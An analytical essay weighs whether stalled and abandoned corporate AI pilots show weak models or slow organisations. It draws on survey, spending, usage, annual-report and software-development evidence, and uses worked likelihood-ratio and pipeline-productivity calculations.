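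Rapid progress in AI gives companies another reason to run pilots without committing to them. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys now, it earns money at once, but its system captures only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and teaches the firm how to use AI, and the firm can decide whether to deploy after seeing how good the next models are. When a pilot and a full deployment teach the firm equally much, faster expected progress favours the pilot if

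chance that later deployment will be profitable > share of later improvement that today's system would capture

With an 80% chance and a 30% share, for example, better prospects for AI make the firm less inclined to deploy today but more likely to deploy later. Many pilots could therefore be unfinished now and many tools still reach production later. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, derives this from assumptions rather than company data, and leaves out competitors, which might harm a firm that waits.

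Max Claps of the research firm IDC applies similar reasoning to government in *AI and Data Exchange 2025* (2025). He thinks an agency that retires 20% to 30% of its AI uses may have a good process for stopping those that do not prove their value, while one that retires none may have stopped innovating or may be trying to run too many uses. In Das and colleagues' data, agencies had retired 24% of the matched pre-deployment uses and 17% of the pilots a year later.

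This argument could be used to excuse almost any failure rate, so it needs a test. If companies abandon more pilots because experiments are cheap, the cost per pilot should fall and the number of tools reaching production should hold steady or rise. If the tools are disappointing, that number should eventually fall. S&P Global's finding that many more companies were abandoning most of their projects fits either explanation. The same survey found that more organisations had deployed generative AI than had expected to, which slightly favours the explanation that experiments are cheap.

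### Old models in new results

Published results may also describe AI systems that are one or two generations old. S&P Global's abandonment figures date from late 2024, and if a typical abandoned project had run for eight months by then, it began early that year. A forecaster who cites them in December 2026 is using evidence about models almost three years old. The federal pilot data is dated too, since the pilots were under way by the end of 2024 and Das and colleagues' analysis appeared in November 2026.

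Slow purchasing adds to the lag. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget, told a conference that government acquisition and security checks often take so long that agencies get only outdated technology. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, and that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale.

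The lag matters less if a company can put a new model into an existing tool. In an afternoon, the insurer might replace the model that drafts its claims letters and keep everything else. If it has to rebuild the tool, it may end the first pilot and start a second, which a survey could record as one failure and one unfinished case. An old conversion rate is probably too low for pilots that begin now if earlier pilots stopped because the models made too many mistakes. If they stopped because the legal department refused to sign, a newer model may make little difference.

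## Does a stalled pilot say anything about the technology?

Even a perfectly measured conversion rate would be of little use to a forecaster if companies abandoned most pilots of every new technology, including technologies that later spread. Companies came to depend on business software, for example, even though surveys kept finding that most software projects went wrong.

### Failed software projects since 1994

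The most cited figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm that surveyed 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications for its 1994 CHAOS report. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), 16.2% of the projects finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature. Another 52.7% produced working software but ran late, went over budget and left out features. Companies cancelled the remaining 31.1%.

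Standish kept publishing such figures for decades. The results up to 2009 below come from *Software Process Models and Analysis on Failure of Software Development Projects* (2013), and those for 2020 from *Simulating the Software Development Lifecycle* (2023):

| Year | Succeeded | Failed outright | Fell short of full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16% | 31% | 84% |
| 1996 | 27% | 40% | 73% |
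| 1998 | 26% | 28% | 74% |
| 2000 | 28% | 23% | 72% |
| 2002 | 34% | 15% | 66% |
| 2004 | 29% | 18% | 71% |
| 2009 | 32% | 24% | 68% |
| 2020 | 31% | 19% | 69% |

The success rate of software projects was slightly lower in 2020 than in 2002, yet software spread into almost every part of business over that period. A forecaster who had expected software to stall because two-thirds of projects fell short would have been badly wrong.

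Many of these projects may not have been failures in any useful sense. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef object that Standish's definition of success measures only how accurately companies estimate cost, time and features. The definition is also one-sided, because a project that costs half its budget passes and one that costs slightly more than its budget does not. If a company's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, each project has an even chance of meeting each of its three targets. If the three are independent, only 0.5³ = 12.5% of projects will count as successes, which is worse than the 1994 result. A manager who doubled every estimate could make nearly all of them count as successes without improving the software. Because companies estimate differently, Eveleens and Verhoef consider the averages meaningless.

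The 1994 sample may also have been biased. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt the report's average cost overrun of 189%, which is much higher than later results from Standish and others. According to *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025), they also objected that Standish had asked executives "to share failure stories".

McKinsey's figures for large IT projects measure results in money rather than as pass or fail. According to IP Carrier (2024), the figures show that projects with initial budgets above $15 million cost 45% more than planned on average and delivered 56% less value than predicted. Such a project can still be worth doing. With those average results, a company that budgeted $15 million for a system it expected to be worth $50 million would pay about $22 million for a system worth $22 million, and break even.

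*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND, includes the widely repeated claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND attributed the number to "some estimates", according to *AI Apocalypse*, a summary of the study, and could not have measured a failure rate from its own 65 interviews. The claim implies that about 40% of other IT projects fail. In Standish's 2020 figures, 19% of IT projects failed outright and 69% fell short of full success, so the 40% must use a different definition of failure. Gartner's surveys asked about AI projects directly and found that roughly half reached production, both before and after ChatGPT's release.

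Software could spread despite its failure rate because companies tried again. If each project independently has a 16.2% chance of success, a company that attempts ten has an 83% chance of at least one success. But if the technology cannot do the work, repeated attempts will all fail for the same reason. A single year's failure rate cannot distinguish between these two situations.

Forecasters need to compare AI pilots with technologies that companies tried and gave up, as well as with software. If those abandoned technologies had failure rates of 99%, then 70% would be encouraging. Reliable figures for them are scarce, partly because few people keep surveying a technology after companies lose interest in it.

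### A worked likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Here the evidence is a report that more than 70% of a technology's projects fail. As an illustration, the probability of such a report might be 0.8 for a technology that later spreads and 0.95 for one that does not. Both numbers are guesses, since nobody has measured them.

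likelihood ratio = 0.8 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. A forecaster who thought a technology had an even chance of spreading starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 0.84 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84 ÷ 1.84, or about 46%.

The answer depends mostly on how often successful technologies get such bad reports:

| Probability of the report if the technology spreads | If it does not spread | Likelihood ratio | A 50% forecast becomes |
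|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 24% |

In Standish's figures, more than 70% of projects fell short of full success in five of eight years, which would suggest about 0.6 instead of 0.8. But software is a single technology, and Standish defined success unusually strictly.

With the original inputs, it would take 13 independent reports to bring the forecast down from 50% to 10%. Articles that all repeat the MIT figure count together as one report.

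A reported failure rate of 70% or less would be much more informative. The probability of such a report is 0.2 if the technology spreads and 0.05 if it does not, so the ratio is 4 and the forecast rises from 50% to 80%. Gartner's finding that about half of AI projects reach production would then be fairly good news for AI. Forecasters should be careful with this result too, because the 0.05 is a guess, and a guess of 0.15 would cut the ratio to 1.3.

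The calculation also assumes that the forecaster hears about a typical survey. If ten independent surveys come out and only the worst reaches the headlines, the reported figure will almost certainly be above 70% for either kind of technology. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the headline should barely change the forecast.

### The reasons companies give

The example is only about whether a technology will spread, but most disagreements about AI are about how soon it will. On that question, why pilots failed matters more than how many failed, because a better model mainly helps pilots that stalled over the old model's mistakes.

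Challapally and colleagues asked executives and ordinary users in their 52 organisations to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how often they faced various barriers. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concerns about the quality of the model's output second. Poor user experience, lack of support from executives and difficulty managing change followed.

The people RAND interviewed put most of the blame on leaders. The most common cause of failure was that people misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem that AI should solve. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* gives the example of managers who ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price with the highest profit margin, but the engineers build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. The other causes were poor data, a focus on the latest technology rather than the users'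 problem, weak infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI.

RAND interviewed data scientists and engineers, who may be quicker to notice their managers' mistakes than their own. Many of their complaints were also about training data. One was that a shop's website had recorded which links customers clicked but not which products were on the screen at the time. An insurer that buys access to a finished language model doesn't need to train one, so poor training data probably matters less for the letter-drafting tool than it did for earlier projects.

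Madrona asked its 150 corporate buyers why pilots fail to convert. Difficulty integrating the tool came first, security and compliance second, and scrutiny of the return on investment third. "Didn't work as promised" came sixth. Madrona concluded that the technology is usually not what stops a pilot, but it invests in technology companies, including AI start-ups, and so has an interest in that answer. Its survey also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. When asked what tips a decision towards production, 65% of buyers put strong adoption and feedback from users among their top three factors, more than chose any other, and users are unlikely to be enthusiastic about a tool that keeps making mistakes.

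Nearly every reason on these lists could have either cause:

| Reason for stopping | If the AI is too weak | If the organisation is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Staff resist the tool | Clerks have seen too many wrong drafts | Clerks dislike any change to their routine |
| Integration is difficult | The tool cannot use the claims system as a clerk would, so engineers must connect the two | The claims system is old and nobody has documented it |
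| Security and compliance | The tool might put one customer's details in another's letter | The legal department takes a year to approve any software |
| The return is too small | Corrections use up most of the time saved | Managers have not found other work for the clerks |

A little arithmetic shows how mistakes can turn up in a survey as a poor return. Suppose a clerk needs 12 minutes to write a letter by hand and 4 minutes to check a draft. If a share e of the drafts is so bad that the clerk has to start again, the average letter takes

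4 + 12e minutes

With 10% bad drafts, a letter takes 5.2 minutes and the tool saves more than half the clerk's time, but with 60% bad drafts, a letter takes 11.2 minutes and the tool saves less than a minute. The manager who cancels that second pilot might truthfully tick "return on investment", although the model caused the poor return. Even a perfect model saves only 8 of the 12 minutes as long as clerks check every letter. To save the other 4, the insurer has to trust the tool enough to stop checking, which depends on the tool's reliability and the insurer's attitude to risk.

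### The "learning gap"

Challapally and colleagues attribute stalled pilots to both the technology and the organisation. They write that success does not seem to depend on model quality, and that the core barrier is learning, because most generative AI systems "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time". Later in the document, they call organisational design the dominant barrier.

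A tool that cannot remember corrections has a technical shortcoming, and the insurer's clerks are not at fault if they have to correct the same mistake every day for three months. Challapally and colleagues can say that model quality is not the problem only because they treat memory as separate from it. But when they asked users about long, complex projects, 90% preferred a human to AI. They attributed this to memory, adaptability and the ability to learn, which an employer would expect of any competent clerk.

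Kahn interpreted the learning gap in nearly the opposite way. He wrote that people and organisations "simply did not understand how to use the AI tools properly", so in his view it was the users who had failed to learn. That would make better staff training the solution, whereas the paper's explanation implies that companies need different tools.

A pilot may also stall because of the software a vendor builds around the model. A corporate lawyer in one of the interviews preferred drafting with ChatGPT to using the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her firm had bought, because ChatGPT's output was better. The vendor claimed that both used the same underlying technology. If so, neither the model nor the firm's pace of change explains her preference, and the likely cause is the vendor's software, which gave her rigid summaries and few ways to adjust them. The same lawyer would not rely on ChatGPT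 for sensitive contracts, because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. A vendor could fix the rigid summaries by redesigning its product. Fixing ChatGPT's lack of memory and repeated mistakes may require better models, though software that stores past corrections could solve part of the problem.

### The case for slow organisations

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the models improve very fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the essay, distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, firms deciding to adopt those products, and the products spreading through society. They think each step has its own speed limit.

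Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test, as hospitals discovered with a sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it partly depended on the doctor having spotted the illness first.

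Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge. A clerk may know that one large customer expects a phone call before any letter refusing a claim. No model can learn this from public text, and what one insurer teaches its tool will not help a hospital. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that firms keep much of their valuable knowledge as trade secrets. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect each industry, and sometimes each company, to need its own slow process of trial and correction. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only hours because it could play against itself without harming anyone. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their mistakes.

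Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having a tool and using it a lot. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They compare this with electricity, which brought large gains only after factory owners redesigned their buildings and the work inside them.

People who build the models often agree that companies are slow. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of AI adoption, "Looking at what's possible, it does feel surprisingly slow" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 2026). The newspaper pointed out that technology leaders have something to sell. Altman also has an incentive to blame disappointing sales on slow customers rather than weak models.

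By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted that models were becoming able to work alone for much longer. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and several colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They criticised Google for withholding the code and for calling a prompt of many thousands of lines a "single prompt", but thought the project added to growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This did not change their view of the economy, because a company that wants to use such agents still has to build products, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators.

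### The case for weak models

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks slow diffusion is an excuse, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls it "cope for missing capabilities". His main argument compares adopting AI with hiring people. Companies hire all the time, even though they can't be sure in advance who is good and a bad hire is expensive. Patel argues that an AI system that could do an office job would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company could copy a good AI worker once it had found one. He also borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them.

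Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He recounts a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and she will have a different small problem next week. A person can learn such tasks from a short explanation, but building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

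Patel's third argument is that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it could replace office workers, who earn tens of trillions worldwide. He puts AI companies' revenue at a factor of 10,000 below those wages, which looks too large a gap. Kahn reported in August 2025 that OpenAI alone had reached $1 billion of revenue in a month. At that rate, if wages are $30 trillion a year, OpenAI's revenue was smaller by a factor of about 2,500, and the gap for the whole industry was smaller still. The gap is still enormous, but revenue is an imperfect measure of how much work AI does. Patel himself expects fierce competition between AI companies, which could push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces.

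The comparison with hiring has a weakness too. A new clerk joins an organisation already set up for clerks, with a manager, a login and an employment contract, and existing laws cover who is responsible for mistakes. An AI clerk would need equivalents of these, and creating them might take years even if the system did the job perfectly. Patel could reply that companies would hurry if the savings were large enough.

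The two views overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor count the gap between what models can do and what they do reliably among the main obstacles to useful agents, and Patel would call that a missing capability. Organisations may also have to change so much because the models are weak. If a tool can write letters but can't handle a whole claim, the insurer must split a clerk's job in two, decide who checks what and retrain people. A tool that could do the entire job would require much less reorganisation. Slow adoption would then result from the models' partial ability, and might not continue once they improved.

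The disagreement matters most for forecasts of later adoption. Patel expects AI that matches human workers within a decade or two and thinks companies will adopt it very quickly. If that happens, today's stalled pilots are a poor guide to later adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the obstacles to remain, so they would treat stalled pilots as evidence of what adoption will be like over the next few decades.

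National statistics can't settle the question. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI would affect jobs slowly because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. But Patel would expect the same figures if models could not do whole jobs, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

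### Changing only the model

A better test would be to change only the model in a stalled pilot. The insurer would keep the same clerks, claims system and legal rules. If the pilot then reached production, the old model was probably the obstacle; otherwise, it was probably something else.

A company that upgrades the model in a stalled pilot and waits cannot tell whether the upgrade made the difference, because its staff also get more used to AI in the meantime. Researchers would need a comparison group. Suppose they found 40 stalled pilots and gave a stronger model to 20 of them at random. If ten of those reached production within six months, compared with four of the other 20, about four of the ten would probably have got there anyway, and the stronger model would account for the other six or so.

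Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carried out part of such an experiment, though not inside a company. They gave the same tasks to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks came from GAIA, which requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning. The other came from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests for refunds and booking changes. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

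One of their measures shows how an accurate agent can still be unreliable. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because users know what to expect from them. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. The insurer could automate the first agent's task and give the second agent's task to a clerk, but it would have to check every result from the third.

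Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their chances of success more accurately, but their results still varied from one attempt to the next. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the customer-service test. A stronger model might therefore have rescued some pilots of routine customer service during this period, but probably fewer pilots of varied, open-ended work. This evidence comes from only two tests, each run with one type of agent software, and models released since mid-2026 may be more reliable.

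Rabanser and colleagues also point out that coding assistants spread widely despite these faults, because a programmer reviews the code before anyone uses it. Many companies that adopted coding assistants quickly have struggled with other AI tools, which is hard to explain if organisations are simply slow. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan similarly finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a bad report does little harm and a wrong purchase costs money. In both cases, adoption seems to depend on how easily people can catch mistakes. If so, more reliable models would speed up adoption most where checking is hardest.

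Other evidence suggests that organisations matter too. Challapally and colleagues found that the best medium-sized companies went from pilot to full implementation in 90 days on average, while large companies took nine months or more. The comparison is unfair because it sets the fastest medium-sized companies against large companies in general, and large companies may attempt harder projects. Still, a threefold difference is hard to attribute to the models alone, since all of these companies could buy much the same ones.

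Companies may already be running rough versions of the model-swapping experiment. In Madrona's survey, 77% of companies reconsidered their AI suppliers at least every six months. If surveys recorded which model each pilot used, when the company changed it and what happened afterwards, forecasters could begin to estimate how many stalled pilots would move into production with a better model.

The effect of a better model could depend a lot on how many pilots stalled because of the model's mistakes. Suppose 25 of 100 pilots reach production and 75 stall. If the model's mistakes stopped 15 of the 75, a model without those faults could raise the conversion rate to at most 40%. If they stopped 60, the rate could rise to at most 85%. The increase would be smaller if some of those pilots then met a second obstacle. For example, if the legal department vetoed half of them, the two rates would be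 about 33% and 55%.

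## What do usage records, spending and company results show?

AI providers log how much customers use their tools, payment companies record what businesses spend on them, and listed companies describe their operations to investors every year. This evidence does not depend on what an executive calls a "pilot" or "production". However, each source misses some companies and some kinds of use, and most measure activity rather than results.

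### Usage records from AI providers

OpenAI sells large organisations a version of its chatbot called ChatGPT Enterprise. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counts each customer's weekly messages, active users and output tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces). Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that had signed up by June 2025.

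If output in June 2025 was 1 unit, the old customers reached about 4 units by March and new customers added 3. About half of the 6-unit increase therefore came from companies that already had the product, and a conversion rate would not count that growth.

Use also accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers in general, since companies at different stages of getting used to the product would not otherwise all speed up at once. Better models are one possible cause, in which case slow organisations were not the only obstacle to heavier use. But a model that writes longer answers raises the token count even if it is no more useful than the old one.

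The chatbot had spread well beyond technical staff. At the average customer six months after sign-up, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of weekly users, and managers and directors about 24%. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company.

All five authors work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors. A larger problem for forecasters is that the data cover only one product. They leave out other suppliers, employees' personal accounts and the interface through which companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The insurer's letter-drafting tool would probably use that interface, so it would not appear in the data. The study therefore provides much more evidence about general-purpose chatbots than about the task-specific tools behind the 95% claim.

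### What companies pay for AI

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, publishes a monthly AI Index. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put AI adoption at 50.4% for March 2026, compared with a US government estimate of 18.9%. Selection could explain the difference if firms that pay for AI were about 4.4 times as likely as other firms to be Ramp customers, according to the selection bias formula used earlier. That is plausible for a young financial technology company. The true ratio may be higher, because the government's figure includes firms that use only free tools and Ramp's does not.

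The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now carries Ramp's data in its public database, which makes the data look more official than it is. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the September figure as more than half "of all businesses", but the figure covers only businesses in Ramp's sample.

A payment is also weak evidence of how much a company uses AI. TechInformed reports that the median business among Ramp's top 1% of adopters spent $7,401 per employee a month, while the median adopter spent $12. Both businesses count equally towards the adoption rate.

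Partly for this reason, Ramp rebuilt the index around spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", although Ramp's own measure was 56% in July. Ramp changed its tracking methods at the same time, so adoption rates before and after the change may not be comparable.

Spending is also a flawed measure of use because prices change. Kharazian (2026) writes in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models are pushing businesses' AI spending down. If the price of a drafted letter halves and the insurer drafts 50% more letters, its bill falls by 25%.

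Ramp's data also suggest that people still start or supervise most of the work companies do with AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use holds steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. If agents worked around the clock without human direction, use would be spread fairly evenly over the week. The weekend drop isn't proof, since an unsupervised agent that answered customers' letters would also use few tokens on a Sunday if few letters arrived.

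### What companies tell investors

Listed American companies file an annual report called a 10-K, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the paragraphs about AI from the 10-Ks of 510 large companies for 2016 to 2025. A language model scored each company from 1 to 5 for each year. A score of 1 means no evidence that the company uses AI, 4 means it uses AI in production and expects a financial result, and 5 means AI is central to its strategy and financial performance.

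In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of them were technology companies.

The 21% figure is not a reliable measure of the share of large companies with AI in production. Yu and colleagues give a score of 3, which they label "pilot", to any company that has built AI into particular products or processes without emphasising the financial effect. The payments company Fiserv scored 3 for reporting that it already used AI in customer service and fraud prevention, which would count as production in most surveys. In 2025, 85% of banks also scored 3.

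The scores also depend on what a company chooses to write. Boeing scored 3 in 2019 and 1 in every year since, though it is unlikely to have stopped using AI altogether. The retailer Best Buy's score fell from 3 in 2022 to 1 in 2024, then returned to 3 in 2025.

Yu and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. Revenue per employee was about 4–5% lower when a company scored 2 or 3 than when it scored 1, and there was no clear difference at 4 or 5. This fits the finding in *Firm Data on AI* that nine in ten executives reported no productivity effect. But outside the technology sector, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 5 runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 8%, so it doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain.

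Profit margins look better. Outside technology, they were 12.6 percentage points higher when a company scored 5 than when it scored 1. But very few companies outside technology had scored 5. The result may also be partly circular, because the definition of a 5 includes AI's importance to financial performance, and a company is more likely to credit AI with good results in a year when its results are good. Yu and colleagues treat all these results as correlations.

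### Linking AI use to accounts and payrolls

A company's accounts can show how it did after it adopted AI, but not how it would have done without it. Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT Enterprise customers to the accounts of listed American companies and found that the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt in later years. Anyone who compared the two groups today would therefore credit AI with part of the lead that adopters already had.

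*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) joined Ramp's spending data to workforce records from the data company Revelio Labs for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, including entry-level jobs. That is evidence against large job losses at these firms so far, but AI may not have caused the increase, because growing companies tend to buy more of everything, including software. The result doesn't establish a productivity gain either, because revenue may have grown more slowly than employment.

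Government registers in Europe cover whole populations of workers or firms, so they are not biased towards one supplier's customers. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) summarises two European studies that seem to disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used Danish administrative data and found that adopting chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours. Czarnitzki and colleagues (2023) found that German firms using AI were more productive.

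Both could be right. If a Danish clerk writes letters faster but works the same hours for the same pay, the change would not show up in data on hours and pay. The German study came out within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so it mostly concerns older kinds of AI. More productive firms may also have been quicker to adopt them.

Agyekum proposes a way to avoid this self-selection problem. Researchers would rank firms by the share of their 2019–2021 payroll that went to occupations whose tasks language models can now do, then check whether the most exposed firms became more productive after ChatGPT appeared. A firm's enthusiasm for AI could not affect its ranking, because the payroll data predate ChatGPT. So far Agyekum has tested the method only on 20,000 simulated firms and has yet to apply it to real Canadian data.

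### Software, from code to customers

Software is the best industry in which to follow a gain from one stage of work to the next, because programmers' tools record almost every step. A programmer saves a small set of changes as a commit. The programmer then puts one or more commits into a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review the changes and add them to the program. Later the team publishes a new version, called a release.

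*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the gain grew with use, to about 1.46 times the old level by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. The true effect could be anywhere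 between about 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level. It could also be lower, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find, and developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

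The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It did not limit spending on coding tools, and its monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Many large companies run mostly on old code, and in the older parts of this company's code developers gained only 12%, which could be due to chance, compared with 44% in newer parts.

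A survey would have counted the company's AI coding tools as in production by the summer of 2025, but most of the gain came afterwards, as developers used them more.

A pull request is still a long way from a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Their estimates combine the effects of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone:

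| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Excluding agents that work alone, coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% rise in commits that includes those agents, which slightly exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly.

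Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. AI can multiply the code, but somebody still has to review it, test it and decide what to publish. With the values they fitted to the data, and with human effort unchanged, the model gives

output of a stage = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where input and output are both relative to their levels without AI. If the input doubles, the output rises by 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises the next stage by at most 59%, because the first term shrinks to zero and leaves 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59.

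Part of the gain is lost at every stage. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of lines by 228%. Applying the formula five times gives predicted increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. The measured increases were 36% for commits and 10% for releases, so the model fits well, although the researchers call it highly stylised.

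The formula is less accurate for agents, which raised pull requests by more than it predicts. Agents can take over some of the later stages, so the gap between code and releases may narrow as they improve. A forecaster who assumes that 140% more coding will always mean 30% more releases may therefore underestimate future releases.

The increase in app releases has not clearly brought more users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in downloads of new Android apps or Chrome browser extensions either.

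People have limited time for apps, so flat downloads do not prove that the new apps are bad. The comparison also leaves out improvements to existing apps and all the software that companies write for themselves. If the insurer's engineers use AI to build a better claims system, it will not appear in app store data, although such systems probably matter more to national productivity than a new phone game.

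### Employees' unofficial use

Company surveys can easily miss employees who use AI through personal accounts. Staff did this at more than 90% of the companies in Challapally and colleagues' sample.

The other records miss much of this AI use too. OpenAI's enterprise data exclude personal accounts. Ramp's data include subscriptions charged to a company card, but not free versions or subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. Annual reports are unlikely to mention such use. Even at the software company that He and colleagues studied, some developers used AI tools for which the researchers had no usage logs.

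Unofficial use makes adoption look lower than it is, and it can also make growth look too fast. Suppose 60 of the insurer's 100 clerks already use chatbots on personal accounts. The insurer then buys official licences, and 70 clerks use them. The provider's enterprise records show a rise from 0 to 70 users, although only ten more clerks use AI than before. Some of the growth in ChatGPT Enterprise may come from people switching from personal accounts in this way. The fourfold growth at existing customers is less prone to this problem, though staff there could also have switched after their employer signed up.

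Use of AI outside enterprise accounts also makes comparisons between companies less reliable. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that some companies they count as non-adopters may use ChatGPT this way. If staff at both adopters and non-adopters use AI, comparing the two groups will understate AI's effect.

### What a forecaster could follow month by month

Only some of these sources appear often enough to follow during a year. The Census Bureau's survey is a useful addition, because it comes out about twice a month and covers businesses of every size:

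| Series | How often | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Ramp's businesses that pay for AI | Monthly | Just over 25% in January, 45% in November | 50% in March, 56% in July and September |
| Share of US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | About twice a month | 10% in October (old question), 18% in December (new question) | 19.8% in late April |
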